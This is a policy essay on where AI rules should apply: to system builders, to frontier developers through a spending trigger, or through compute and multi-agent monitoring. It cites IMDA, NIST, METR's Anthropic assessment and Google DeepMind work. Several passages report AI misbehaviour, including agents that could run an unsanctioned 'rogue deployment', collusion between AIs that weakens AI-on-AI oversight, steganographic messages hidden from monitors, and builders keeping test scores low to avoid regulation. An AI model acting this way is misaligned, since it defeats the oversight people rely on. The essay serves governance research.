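The paper gives no figure for how much a system must add before its builder has duties, and it doesn't settle who would decide. Existing schemes for assessing agents might supply an answer, but they are mostly based on other facts.

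### Schemes for assessing whole systems

Singapore's government has the most developed scheme. In January, its digital minister launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator. IMDA published a fuller version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including agents it bought from others.

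IMDA treats an agent as a model with instructions, memory, tools, controls and logs. The deploying organisation first judges how much harm the agent could do and how likely that is. It mainly considers which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether its actions are reversible, how independently it works and how complex the whole system is. Before release, the organisation tests complete workflows in realistic conditions. It tests agents both individually and together, since agents that behave well alone may fail in combination. It then releases the agent gradually and keeps monitoring it. IMDA suggests a light review for a small prompt change and possibly a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy.

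Two of IMDA's case studies show this in practice. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles the 60% of requests with the lowest risk, with audits every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%. The consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's agents leaked data between departments. It logged in through seven user accounts and asked indirect questions about information each user was not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue.

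These assessments depend on what an agent is allowed to access, and very little on whether it is more capable than its model. An agent with no special ability may need close supervision because it can make payments, while one that is very good at hacking might look fairly safe in a sealed test environment. IMDA's method therefore works for assessing the risk that an organisation's own agent makes a mistake or leaks data, but not the risk that a stranger uses a strong agent to attack someone else.

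US work on agents consists of voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft that NIST's AI centre released in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models and agent systems. The draft is for technical staff at AI developers, deployers and outside testing organisations. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February and focuses on security, common protocols and ways for agents to prove their identity.

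Companies and other respondents asked for more than this when the government requested comments on agent security. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), their most frequent requests included a risk profile specific to agents, limited permissions, monitoring with a way to reverse an agent's actions, and standardised assessment. Work on some of these has begun. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to single agents and multi-agent systems. (Federal agencies have had to use the term "super intelligence" for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) So far the project has produced a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no overlay for agents.

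NIST researchers are also building automated checkers that run inside an agent's workflow, challenge its outputs and save the results in an audit trail that other software can read. An assessor could then see what an agent did as well as how it scored on a test beforehand.

| Scheme | Object | Who assesses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues' proposal | Systems much more capable than their base model | The system provider, with information from the model developer | Not specified |
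| IMDA's framework | An agent's access, autonomy, controls and workflows | The organisation that deploys it | Before release, during use and after significant changes |
| NIST's benchmark draft | Performance of models and agents on automated tests | Developers, deployers or outside evaluators | Whenever they choose to run the tests |
| NIST's planned overlays | Security of single-agent and multi-agent systems | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

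International guidance on testing has a similar gap. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents. Many of its practices apply to agents too, but it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, for the extra problems raised by scaffold design, reliability and test environment setup.

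### Drafting a system trigger

None of these schemes contains a trigger that a legislature could copy to cover the builders Goemans and colleagues have in mind. A simple trigger would rely on a test, named by the regulator, for a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks. A builder would have duties if its system scored at least 40 out of 100 on the test and at least 15 points more than its base model. The first condition excludes weak systems, and the second excludes builders who add little to a model that its developer has already examined. The scores below are invented.

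| System | Base model | System | Gain | Duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot on a strong model | 45 | 30 | −15 | No |
| Start-up's coding agent on the same model | 45 | 52 | 7 | No |
| Customer's team of twenty on the same model | 45 | 68 | 23 | Yes |
| Elaborate scaffold on a small open-weight model | 12 | 34 | 22 | No |
| The same team of twenty on next year's model | 60 | 70 | 10 | No |

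The column for the base model is vague because a model cannot attempt the test without some scaffold, and the regulator has to choose which one to use as the standard of comparison. Almost any agent with a terminal will show a large gain over a bare chat window, but almost none will show a large gain over a very good coding agent.

The regulator must also set a compute budget. Just giving a model twenty independent tries, as in the earlier calculation, would raise its score from 10 to 88. If the regulator gives both sides of the comparison the same budget, the trigger won't measure inference gain. If it doesn't, any customer who pays for more attempts could become a regulated builder.

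In the last row of the table, the team scores 70 on next year's model, higher than before, yet its builder loses its duties because the model has improved faster than the system. Also, no system can add 15 points to a model that already scores more than 85. Measuring the gain in odds of success would remove this ceiling. A rise from 90% to 97%, for example, takes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. But it would not restore the builder's duties, because the team's gain is smaller on the new model by that measure too.

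A better comparison would be the highest score the model's developer has reported from its own tests. Suppose the developer's testers got 55 out of the first model with the best scaffold they tried, and duties begin 5 points above that. The team of twenty, which scored 68, would then have duties. If the testers get 66 out of next year's model, duties would begin at 71 and the team's 70 would fall just below the line, but the developer would already have tested nearly the same level of ability. Builders would then be responsible mainly for what the developer had not seen, which is close to the reason Goemans and colleagues give for involving them. A careless developer could still report a low score and pass the work on to its customers, so the regulator would also need to check the developer's tests.

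NIST may help with measurement, though perhaps on a different basis. In November 2026 it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. Uplift usually means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. A human baseline does not jump every time a company releases a model. But comparing a system with that baseline does not separate the builder's contribution from the model's, so uplift would suit a capability threshold for the whole system better than a trigger based on gain.

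Builders would also have reasons to keep their scores down. One could test a version with fewer agents and raise the limit after approval. Another could sell a scaffold without a model and let each customer connect one, so that no single firm had built the system. NIST's advice on cheating in agent tests includes reading transcripts of the runs, closing loopholes in the tasks and standardising which tools an agent may use. That advice is mainly for agents that score too high by cheating, whereas a builder avoiding regulation wants a low score. Transcripts would still help if they showed an agent ignoring tools it normally uses. Commercial pressure would do no more to keep these scores accurate than it does for developers' own scores for dangerous abilities.

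Even a well-drafted trigger works only if the builder submits to tests. It could work for companies that sell agents and want to keep selling them, but the state-sponsored group that built a scaffold around Claude Code would not have reported test results to a regulator.

### Two objections

One of the two objections Goemans and colleagues raise to their own proposal is that the base model still limits what scaffolds and extra compute can achieve. They concede that Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the model is still the best place to intervene. They reply that the minimum ability available to everyone is rising, so more people can do dangerous things even if frontier models are still the most capable.

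The reply holds where the dangerous level of ability lies below the frontier. If a task needs a score of 60 and the best model reaches 80, a scaffold that lifts a cheap model from 40 to 60 does not raise the maximum, but it adds many potential attackers. This does not by itself support duties on system builders, because some of those attackers will assemble their own systems from published parts. It better supports the paper's call for societal resilience, which includes measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The claim that elaborate scaffolds add more to better models matters to both sides, because it makes the model more important as a limit and a test of the model alone a poorer guide to what people will build with it.

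The other objection is that alternatives to model-level rules are premature. System governance must cover a very large and varied group of builders, the paper's proposals for monitoring cloud computing face legal and technical obstacles, and a patchwork of new rules could spread regulators' resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues do not claim that every proposal is ready, but they argue that waiting for model-level governance to fail visibly would leave everyone unprepared. This is a weak argument for imposing legal duties now but a good one for research and preparation, which is what they recommend: better measurements of non-model gains, continuous monitoring, forecasting and feasibility studies.

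The objection is strongest against a trigger based on measured gain, because the methods needed to test agents are still in draft or unwritten. It is weaker against requiring organisations to assess the agents they deploy, as IMDA recommends, because they can list an agent's tools and permissions without knowing how much more capable it is than its underlying model. A legislature that wanted to act now could more easily start with this requirement. It would get better control of agents that make mistakes, but little control over the unusually capable systems that prompted Goemans and colleagues' proposal.

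## The case for regulating the developer

A trigger based on measured gain forces a regulator to separate a system from the model inside it, and to do so again whenever either changes. A rule about companies avoids that work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which the law would cover the few firms that spend the most on developing advanced AI and address the risks of everything those firms do. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office shortly after writing the paper. The two offer their argument as exploratory, keep a smaller role for rules on models and uses, and leave aside narrow software such as programs that process insurance claims.

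### From the model to the company

Like Goemans and colleagues, Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the gains a model gets from scaffolds and inference compute. They conclude that the law should begin with the company that makes both the model and the system, rather than with either one.

Advocates of regulating the developer use OpenAI's o1 as their main example. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the next generation was expected to be much larger than GPT-4. Instead OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. People disagree about whether o1 would have crossed the bill's threshold. The far smaller o1-mini almost certainly would not have, although it also beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size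 o1 in both subjects. A law aimed at the next generation of dangerous models would therefore have missed some of them, including models with the kind of coding ability that matters for cyberattacks.

Legislators could define training compute more carefully, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the definition to get harder to write. If models learn continually during use, all the compute used to run them might count as training compute. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that falls below it. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor inherits the duties, and what happens if human researchers made half the discovery. Each state could answer differently, so the same model could carry duties in one state and none in another.

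They also reject starting the duties when a model shows a dangerous ability. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar incentive in developers' tests of their own models. If the trigger is spending instead, a developer can't escape the law by not looking. It still has a reason not to look, though, because the duties may require it to delay a release if it finds a dangerous ability.

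This argument is stronger against using capability thresholds to decide which firms the law covers than against applying them to firms already covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might one day cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, if legislators write the rule cautiously.

Rules on uses avoid the problem of choosing which models to regulate, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they burden far more people. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to work, credit or other services. The bill counted small decisions that led to a larger one, so an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm picks who sees the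 advertisement. Rules on uses also come too late for some dangers. If training has left a model inclined to deceive or blackmail the people who use it, those people can hardly be responsible for detecting that.

That criticism applies more to broad discrimination laws than to Goemans and colleagues' proposal, which exempts most builders. It also applies to a legislature that tries to list in advance every potentially dangerous use of a general-purpose agent.

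### The spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute defines covered research and development as any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models will reason and solve problems across many fields about as well as people, or better. It then covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on that activity in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

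Suppose a firm spent $700 million last year and has budgeted $1.1 billion for this year. The law would cover it from January, before it had trained anything large. If it then cut its spending to $500 million, it would still have duties the following year because of what it had already spent. The $1 billion threshold is only an example. A legislature could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or require both high spending and a large model.

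The developer in the running example, whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, has no duties under California's 10^26 threshold, but a spending trigger would cover it if its research cost more than $1 billion a year. The same goes for Anthropic's 2026 models. The evidence from Kaplan counts against measuring a single training run, but much less against a trigger that adds up experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

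The spending threshold will still go out of date. The cost of a given level of ability falls, a firm can distil a larger firm's model for much less than $1 billion, and spending by ordinary technology companies may rise past the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that it would need changing less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their products and are easier for generalist legislators to follow. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators liked the older arrangement because scaling up pretraining took so many chips and so much energy that they could see who was doing it and roughly predict the result. A spending threshold would still let them see who is developing the models, but it would not help them predict the result.

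The scheme is based on finance and insurance regulation. American law often regulates financial firms according to characteristics such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators examine individual products, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking. A system with hundreds of millions of users faces new jailbreaks and new ways of hiding hostile instructions in web pages, so its safety depends on what the company does after release.

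### What the duties would examine

The paper takes no position on how strict the duties should be. They could range from regular disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspection required of nuclear plants. In between, a firm might have to follow a written risk protocol, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in outside auditors before its riskiest decisions.

Developers' duties would extend to risks that no test of a model can reveal. A firm might guard a valuable algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains a powerful model of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. A regulator could hardly prevent the theft by listing the dangerous secrets, because the list would help thieves.

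Several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are systems built from models. One is a team of dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel, none of which took much compute to train. Another is a model that a developer uses internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the strategies, staff and other software around it. The most telling example combines a very capable agent that lacks non-public knowledge of biological threats with a much weaker model that has it. Testers might reasonably clear each model, but a developer that lets them work together creates a risk that neither test would show.

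Regular disclosure would also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. Every few months, say, a firm would disclose any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models and systems it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between those dates, it would report any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether it called the change a new model, an update or a new scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that the gain would still be difficult to measure.

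### METR at Anthropic

METR, an evaluation group, has already begun assessing whole companies without a statute requiring it. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI "for each company as an entity" instead of one model at a time. By June, METR had examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how staff used them. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A regulator who looked only at released products would have missed these agents.

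According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October 2026 METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

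Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on tasks that a computer can grade may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

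METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, which fits Kaplan's account of the company's progress. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The acceleration came from researchers and AI working together inside one firm. If a rule covered only finished models, regulators would notice the acceleration late, after it had produced better models, and could not tell where it came from.

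The assessment also tested the company's own statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

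Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair, since publishing a method for faster progress could spread the danger METR was measuring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had said much the same when it announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees, naming compute and training information as commercially sensitive. But a regulator with legal powers could read such evidence in confidence. METR had to accept the company's terms, and it acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised the redactions.

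### Where the compute goes

METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this split as one of three public measures of progress, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well staff oversee AI agents, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures.

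*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a way to verify such figures. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI and human reviewers would classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable, and a job that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and might publish the totals every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean propose that companies then move compute away from capabilities research, and they illustrate the change with these shares.

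| Use of the company's compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, mainly on safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. By their rough estimate, a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in ability driven by AI that improves AI, by about a year.

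In Larsen and Dean's full proposal, the log for a research job also records which agent started it and which other agents and jobs it started. An auditor could therefore trace a team of twenty agents working inside the company without deciding whether the team is a model or a system. This would help anyone worried about assembled systems.

A firm could cheat by describing capabilities work as safety work, or by running experiments on somebody else's chips, which the log would leave out. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because firms would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the firm's compute, a firm reporting 15% could be using 21%. Larsen and Dean would also have the company publish descriptions of, for example, thirty non-capabilities projects chosen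 at random. They would put the figures at first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in a document with heavier penalties for lying, such as a financial disclosure.

The extra compute for customers complicates the question of assembled systems, because some customers build agents. Customers' share of a firm's compute rises from about a fifth to half. Unless the firm's total compute shrinks, a rule that slows research inside the laboratory could make it cheaper to run a team of twenty agents outside it. The log would show the customer's account and the compute used, but it would not include a transcript of what the agents did if the contract forbids the company to keep the customer's data.

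### Objections

A company might avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries, so that two of them spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this. Under banking law, regulators check whether firms are under common control. Under labour law, the test is whether firms operate as one enterprise in practice, and under company law, a judge can disregard a sham subsidiary's separate legal status. With so few firms to watch, such a split would be easy to notice.

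Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about proliferation. If models well behind the frontier became good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the largest firms would not contain the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for these other systems. They favour heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, because strict rules on possessing and using models might threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without cooperation between countries. They add that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, which is true but does not address the danger from other models.

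Open-weight models make this worse. The law could require the company that develops one to test it and protect its weights until release, but after that no firm controls the copies. The comparison with banking no longer fits, because a downloaded model is more like the drug that has left the factory, except that its new owners can also alter it. Entity-based rules could influence the decision to publish but could do little afterward.

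A different complaint about licensing is that it protects the companies already at the top. A high spending threshold exempts most start-ups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as a reason to prefer it, but firms just above the threshold are still at a disadvantage to much larger ones. If compliance costs every firm a hypothetical $30 million a year, that is 3% of a $1 billion research budget and 0.3% of a $10 billion one. A duty to disclose would probably not stop the smaller firm from growing, but having to obtain a licence before spending more might, especially if the regulator took a year to decide and larger rivals already had theirs.

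Private certification could have a milder version of the same effect. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a criticism of Ball's later writing, describes a popular plan in which governments set safety goals and licensed private organisations verify that AI systems meet them. Firms that join would gain a better reputation, among other rewards. The essay questions how independent the verifiers would be. It also argues that the debate treats AI as a single object, although its layers need different rules. This objection is partly right about company-wide regulation, because a duty to manage all of a firm's risks can justify almost any demand unless the statute names the risks.

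A firm can also meet company-wide duties on paper, by appointing a risk officer and filing a framework, without changing how it works. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. A regulator who only checked that a report existed would have passed it. METR noticed the fault because its staff understood the research and read the argument. Regulators therefore need expert readers with access to the underlying records, which costs more than collecting forms but is feasible for a small number of companies.

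### Systems inside and outside the laboratory

Entity-based rules work best for systems that large laboratories build for themselves, such as Google DeepMind's Big Sleep and the research agents METR studied. The rules apply however small the models are, whether or not the public sees the system, and whether its parts are dangerous separately or only together. For these systems, they work better than a compute threshold, and better than Goemans and colleagues' duties would if those applied only to firms that sell systems.

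The start-up behind the coding agent might have no duties, and its size is only part of the reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition counts activity intended to develop or train models. Writing a scaffold for another company's finished model is neither, so a company could spend $2 billion on scaffolds without having duties, although heavy fine-tuning might count. They would reply that, for the foreseeable future, the most widely used systems will come from the frontier developers or firms acting for them. That may be true, but an attacker needs only one very capable system, even if few people use it.

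| System | Would the trigger cover its builder? | What could the model's developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's internal team of agents | Yes | Test, monitor and stop it |
| The start-up's coding agent, on a model it pays to use | No | Monitor requests, limit or end access |
| The customer's team of twenty, on the same model | No | The same, if it can tell that the requests belong together |
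| A scaffold on downloaded weights | No | Nothing after release |

The two middle rows show how a law could reach outside systems indirectly. It could require a covered developer to monitor how customers use its models. That requirement would have covered the use of Claude Code by the state-sponsored group that built its scaffold around it. But the developer sees requests and responses, while the system's tools and other models may run elsewhere. A customer can also split its work among several developers so that none of them sees all of it.

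A legislature could close part of the gap by adding systems to the definition, so that spending on scaffolds counted towards the $1 billion. Large software firms would then have duties for the agents they build. The start-up would not, because a good scaffold costs very little compared with a model. A threshold low enough to include the start-up would also include thousands of ordinary software companies.

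## The case for watching running compute and interacting agents

A spending trigger misses the customer's team of twenty agents, but the team still has to run on someone's chips and act on someone's websites, files or accounts. Some researchers would apply the rules at those points. They expect some dangerous abilities to appear only when a modest model runs for a very long time, or when agents from several companies work together, so that no single model, system or firm has the ability on its own. Those who supply the computing power and those who deal with the agents would be best placed to notice these abilities.

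### What model providers can already observe

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty measures that apply while a model runs and rates how close each one is to use. It bases the ratings mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer their customers.

| Kind of measure | Already in commercial use | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, which records what is running | Amount of text processed per request; amount of hidden reasoning; region that handled the request; account that sent it | Logs of which parts of a model a request activates (two to three years); power used per request (speculative) |
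| Verification, which shows whether the records are true | Signatures on tool calls and reasoning; reports of ability tests; logs of documents the model consulted; visible reasoning | Evidence from secure hardware of which model ran (two to three years); a mathematical proof for each output, or a hardware-backed certificate (five to ten years) |
| Enforcement, which limits use | Access terms for each customer; filters on answers; limits by region; caps on the rate of use; permissions for agents; sealed environments for tools; off-switches | None |

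Fifteen of the twenty are therefore "currently deployable", but the label means only that a large provider already runs the underlying technology, and the result may not satisfy a regulator. Anthropic and Google, for example, sign a model's reasoning so that their own servers can detect tampering when a customer sends it back, but an outsider cannot use the signature to prove where the reasoning came from. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

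For the team of twenty, these measures would show the provider which account sent the requests, how much reasoning they used, and what each copy of the model asked its tools to do. The provider could then block an answer, or slow or close the account.

How well this works depends on whom the provider is trying to stop. Ansari rates thirteen of the measures adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model on its own servers, none is adequate and seventeen fail outright, because nearly all the measures need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Retraining a model can also remove its refusals. A separate filter or an account cap still works after that, but only while the model runs on a provider's platform.

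Ansari sees the campaign against money laundering as the closest existing arrangement. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and officials adjust the reporting thresholds over time. More than 200 jurisdictions take part, and without that cooperation money would move to places that didn't check. AI requests cross borders just as easily, since one can come from a user in one country, go to a provider based in a second and run in a data centre in a third. This also means more governments can regulate AI, because a country with no large training clusters can still regulate how people within its borders use it.

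### Cloud companies as monitors

The company that owns the chips is sometimes different from the one that trained the model. Goemans and colleagues call rules for such chip owners "cloud governance" and describe three methods, none of which they consider proven.

Customer checks, which banks call "know your customer", would require a cloud company to establish who is renting its machines and why. Critics have argued that these checks conflict with other rules, particularly privacy rules.

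Content monitoring would examine what customers do with the machines. If the cloud company serves the model itself, an automated classifier could look for a few kinds of misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens, and save logs only when it was very confident. According to Ansari, Google's cloud service already goes further for designated models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, by keeping prompts and responses for 60 days regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. But a customer who rents bare machines and installs a model on them sends no prompts to the cloud company. Monitoring that customer would need better confidential computing, which processes data inside sealed hardware so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

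Pattern monitoring would ignore content and look for unusual amounts of inference compute. It is suited to detecting tasks that attract attackers and benefit from a lot of compute, such as searching code for security flaws. Ansari points out that an alarm based on compute, like a training threshold, goes out of date as models become more efficient.

Its bigger problem is that many honest customers use a lot of compute too. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are looking for flaws to exploit. If an alarm for heavy use flags 90% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else, it flags nine attackers and about 2,000 innocent customers. These numbers are invented, but any alarm for rare behaviour has this difficulty.

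Goemans and colleagues therefore think the methods are most promising when combined. Suppose a content classifier catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of other customers, and the two alarms make their mistakes independently. Only about 27 customers will set off both, seven of them attackers, and staff could reasonably read the logs of that many.

The mistakes would not be independent, however, because some legitimate work looks just like an attack. If 300 of the customers are security firms that look for flaws to fix, and they set off both alarms as often as attackers do, the list grows to about 243 with the same seven attackers on it. Customer checks would let the company remove the verified firms and return to about 27, but an attacker who had successfully posed as a security firm would also come off the list. Identity checks therefore matter most for the customers whose activity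 is hardest to judge.

Catching an attacker who divided the work among several cloud companies would require those companies to share information about their customers, which makes the privacy problem worse. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, which most democracies regulate more strictly than financial reporting. That comparison is a good reason to begin monitoring with the few kinds of misuse that could do the most harm.

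### When agents meet one another

Compute logs show that agents are running but may reveal little about how they affect one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents fail by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but cannot combine their actions. In one of the report's experiments, two copies of an early OpenAI model had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle in simulated traffic. Unspecialised copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers also trained one copy on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. That pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations because the two rules, each sensible on its own, conflicted when the copies shared a road.

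Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In a test where groups of language models shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced models exhausted the resource in nearly half the runs. Aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent such conflict, because the users may want incompatible things.

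Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations began adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Such algorithms can learn to keep prices high even if no one intends it, and these were much simpler than today's agents. Collusion between AIs would also undermine safety methods that rely on one AI checking another.

Like IMDA, Hammond and colleagues want agents tested together as well as separately, so that developers could hold back a release. But testing rival companies' agents together would mean sharing unreleased products, so government AI institutes might need to organise the tests. For agents already in use, regulators could require automatic pauses, like the temporary halt in trading that interrupted the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later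 studies found that trading algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse.

There is less evidence for the most alarming possibility, that a group of agents acquires dangerous abilities or goals of its own. Small demonstrations exist, including one in which a capable model and one without safeguards together produced harmful code that neither could reliably write alone. As of February 2025, however, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective with goals of its own, or in which such a collective posed an obvious risk.

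### A market with rules for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prepare for that possibility anyway. The paper, from Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one company will build AGI as a single system. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear across many agents, none of which has it alone.

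Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to find company filings and market news. Agent C extracts the figures from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. Each agent is a specialist, but together they can produce the whole report. The argument is that a group able to do enough kinds of work this way becomes general.

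The economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialized models and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared protocols for communication between agents make this easier. A group of agents could become generally capable suddenly, through a better program for distributing tasks, and nobody might notice because no developer would have a new model to test. If a single model becomes fully general first, Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis about the order of events will be wrong, but they also intend their safeguards for groups of generally capable agents.

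One proposal is to have agents do business in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and the ordinary financial system by gates that overseers monitor. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a verified legal owner, and would register for a role that limits which data and tools it can use. A tamper-proof ledger would record its decisions and transactions. Before a risky job, an agent might have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

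The market's operators would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over the computing power, or a cluster of agents that keeps working together and solving harder problems. They could first raise fees or slow particular agents, and in an emergency pause all non-essential activity. They would keep some of the triggers secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues add three other layers of protection: minimum safety standards for each agent, independent human overseers, and outside rules on liability and insurance.

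Under this plan, regulators would examine transactions they can read instead of the inner workings of one enormous model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents might therefore be easier to govern than a single AGI. This advantage depends on the agents communicating openly. Hammond and colleagues report that AI agents are capable of steganography, hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, so regulators could miss collusion even with a complete record of transactions.

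Separating the market from the world also costs money, because agents are valuable for what they can do outside it. Every gate is a possible escape route, and agents could produce more requests than human reviewers can check. Safe agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. The system also needs a central operator, and anyone who captured that operator, including a powerful group of agents, could turn off the protections. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and offer the plan as a research programme.

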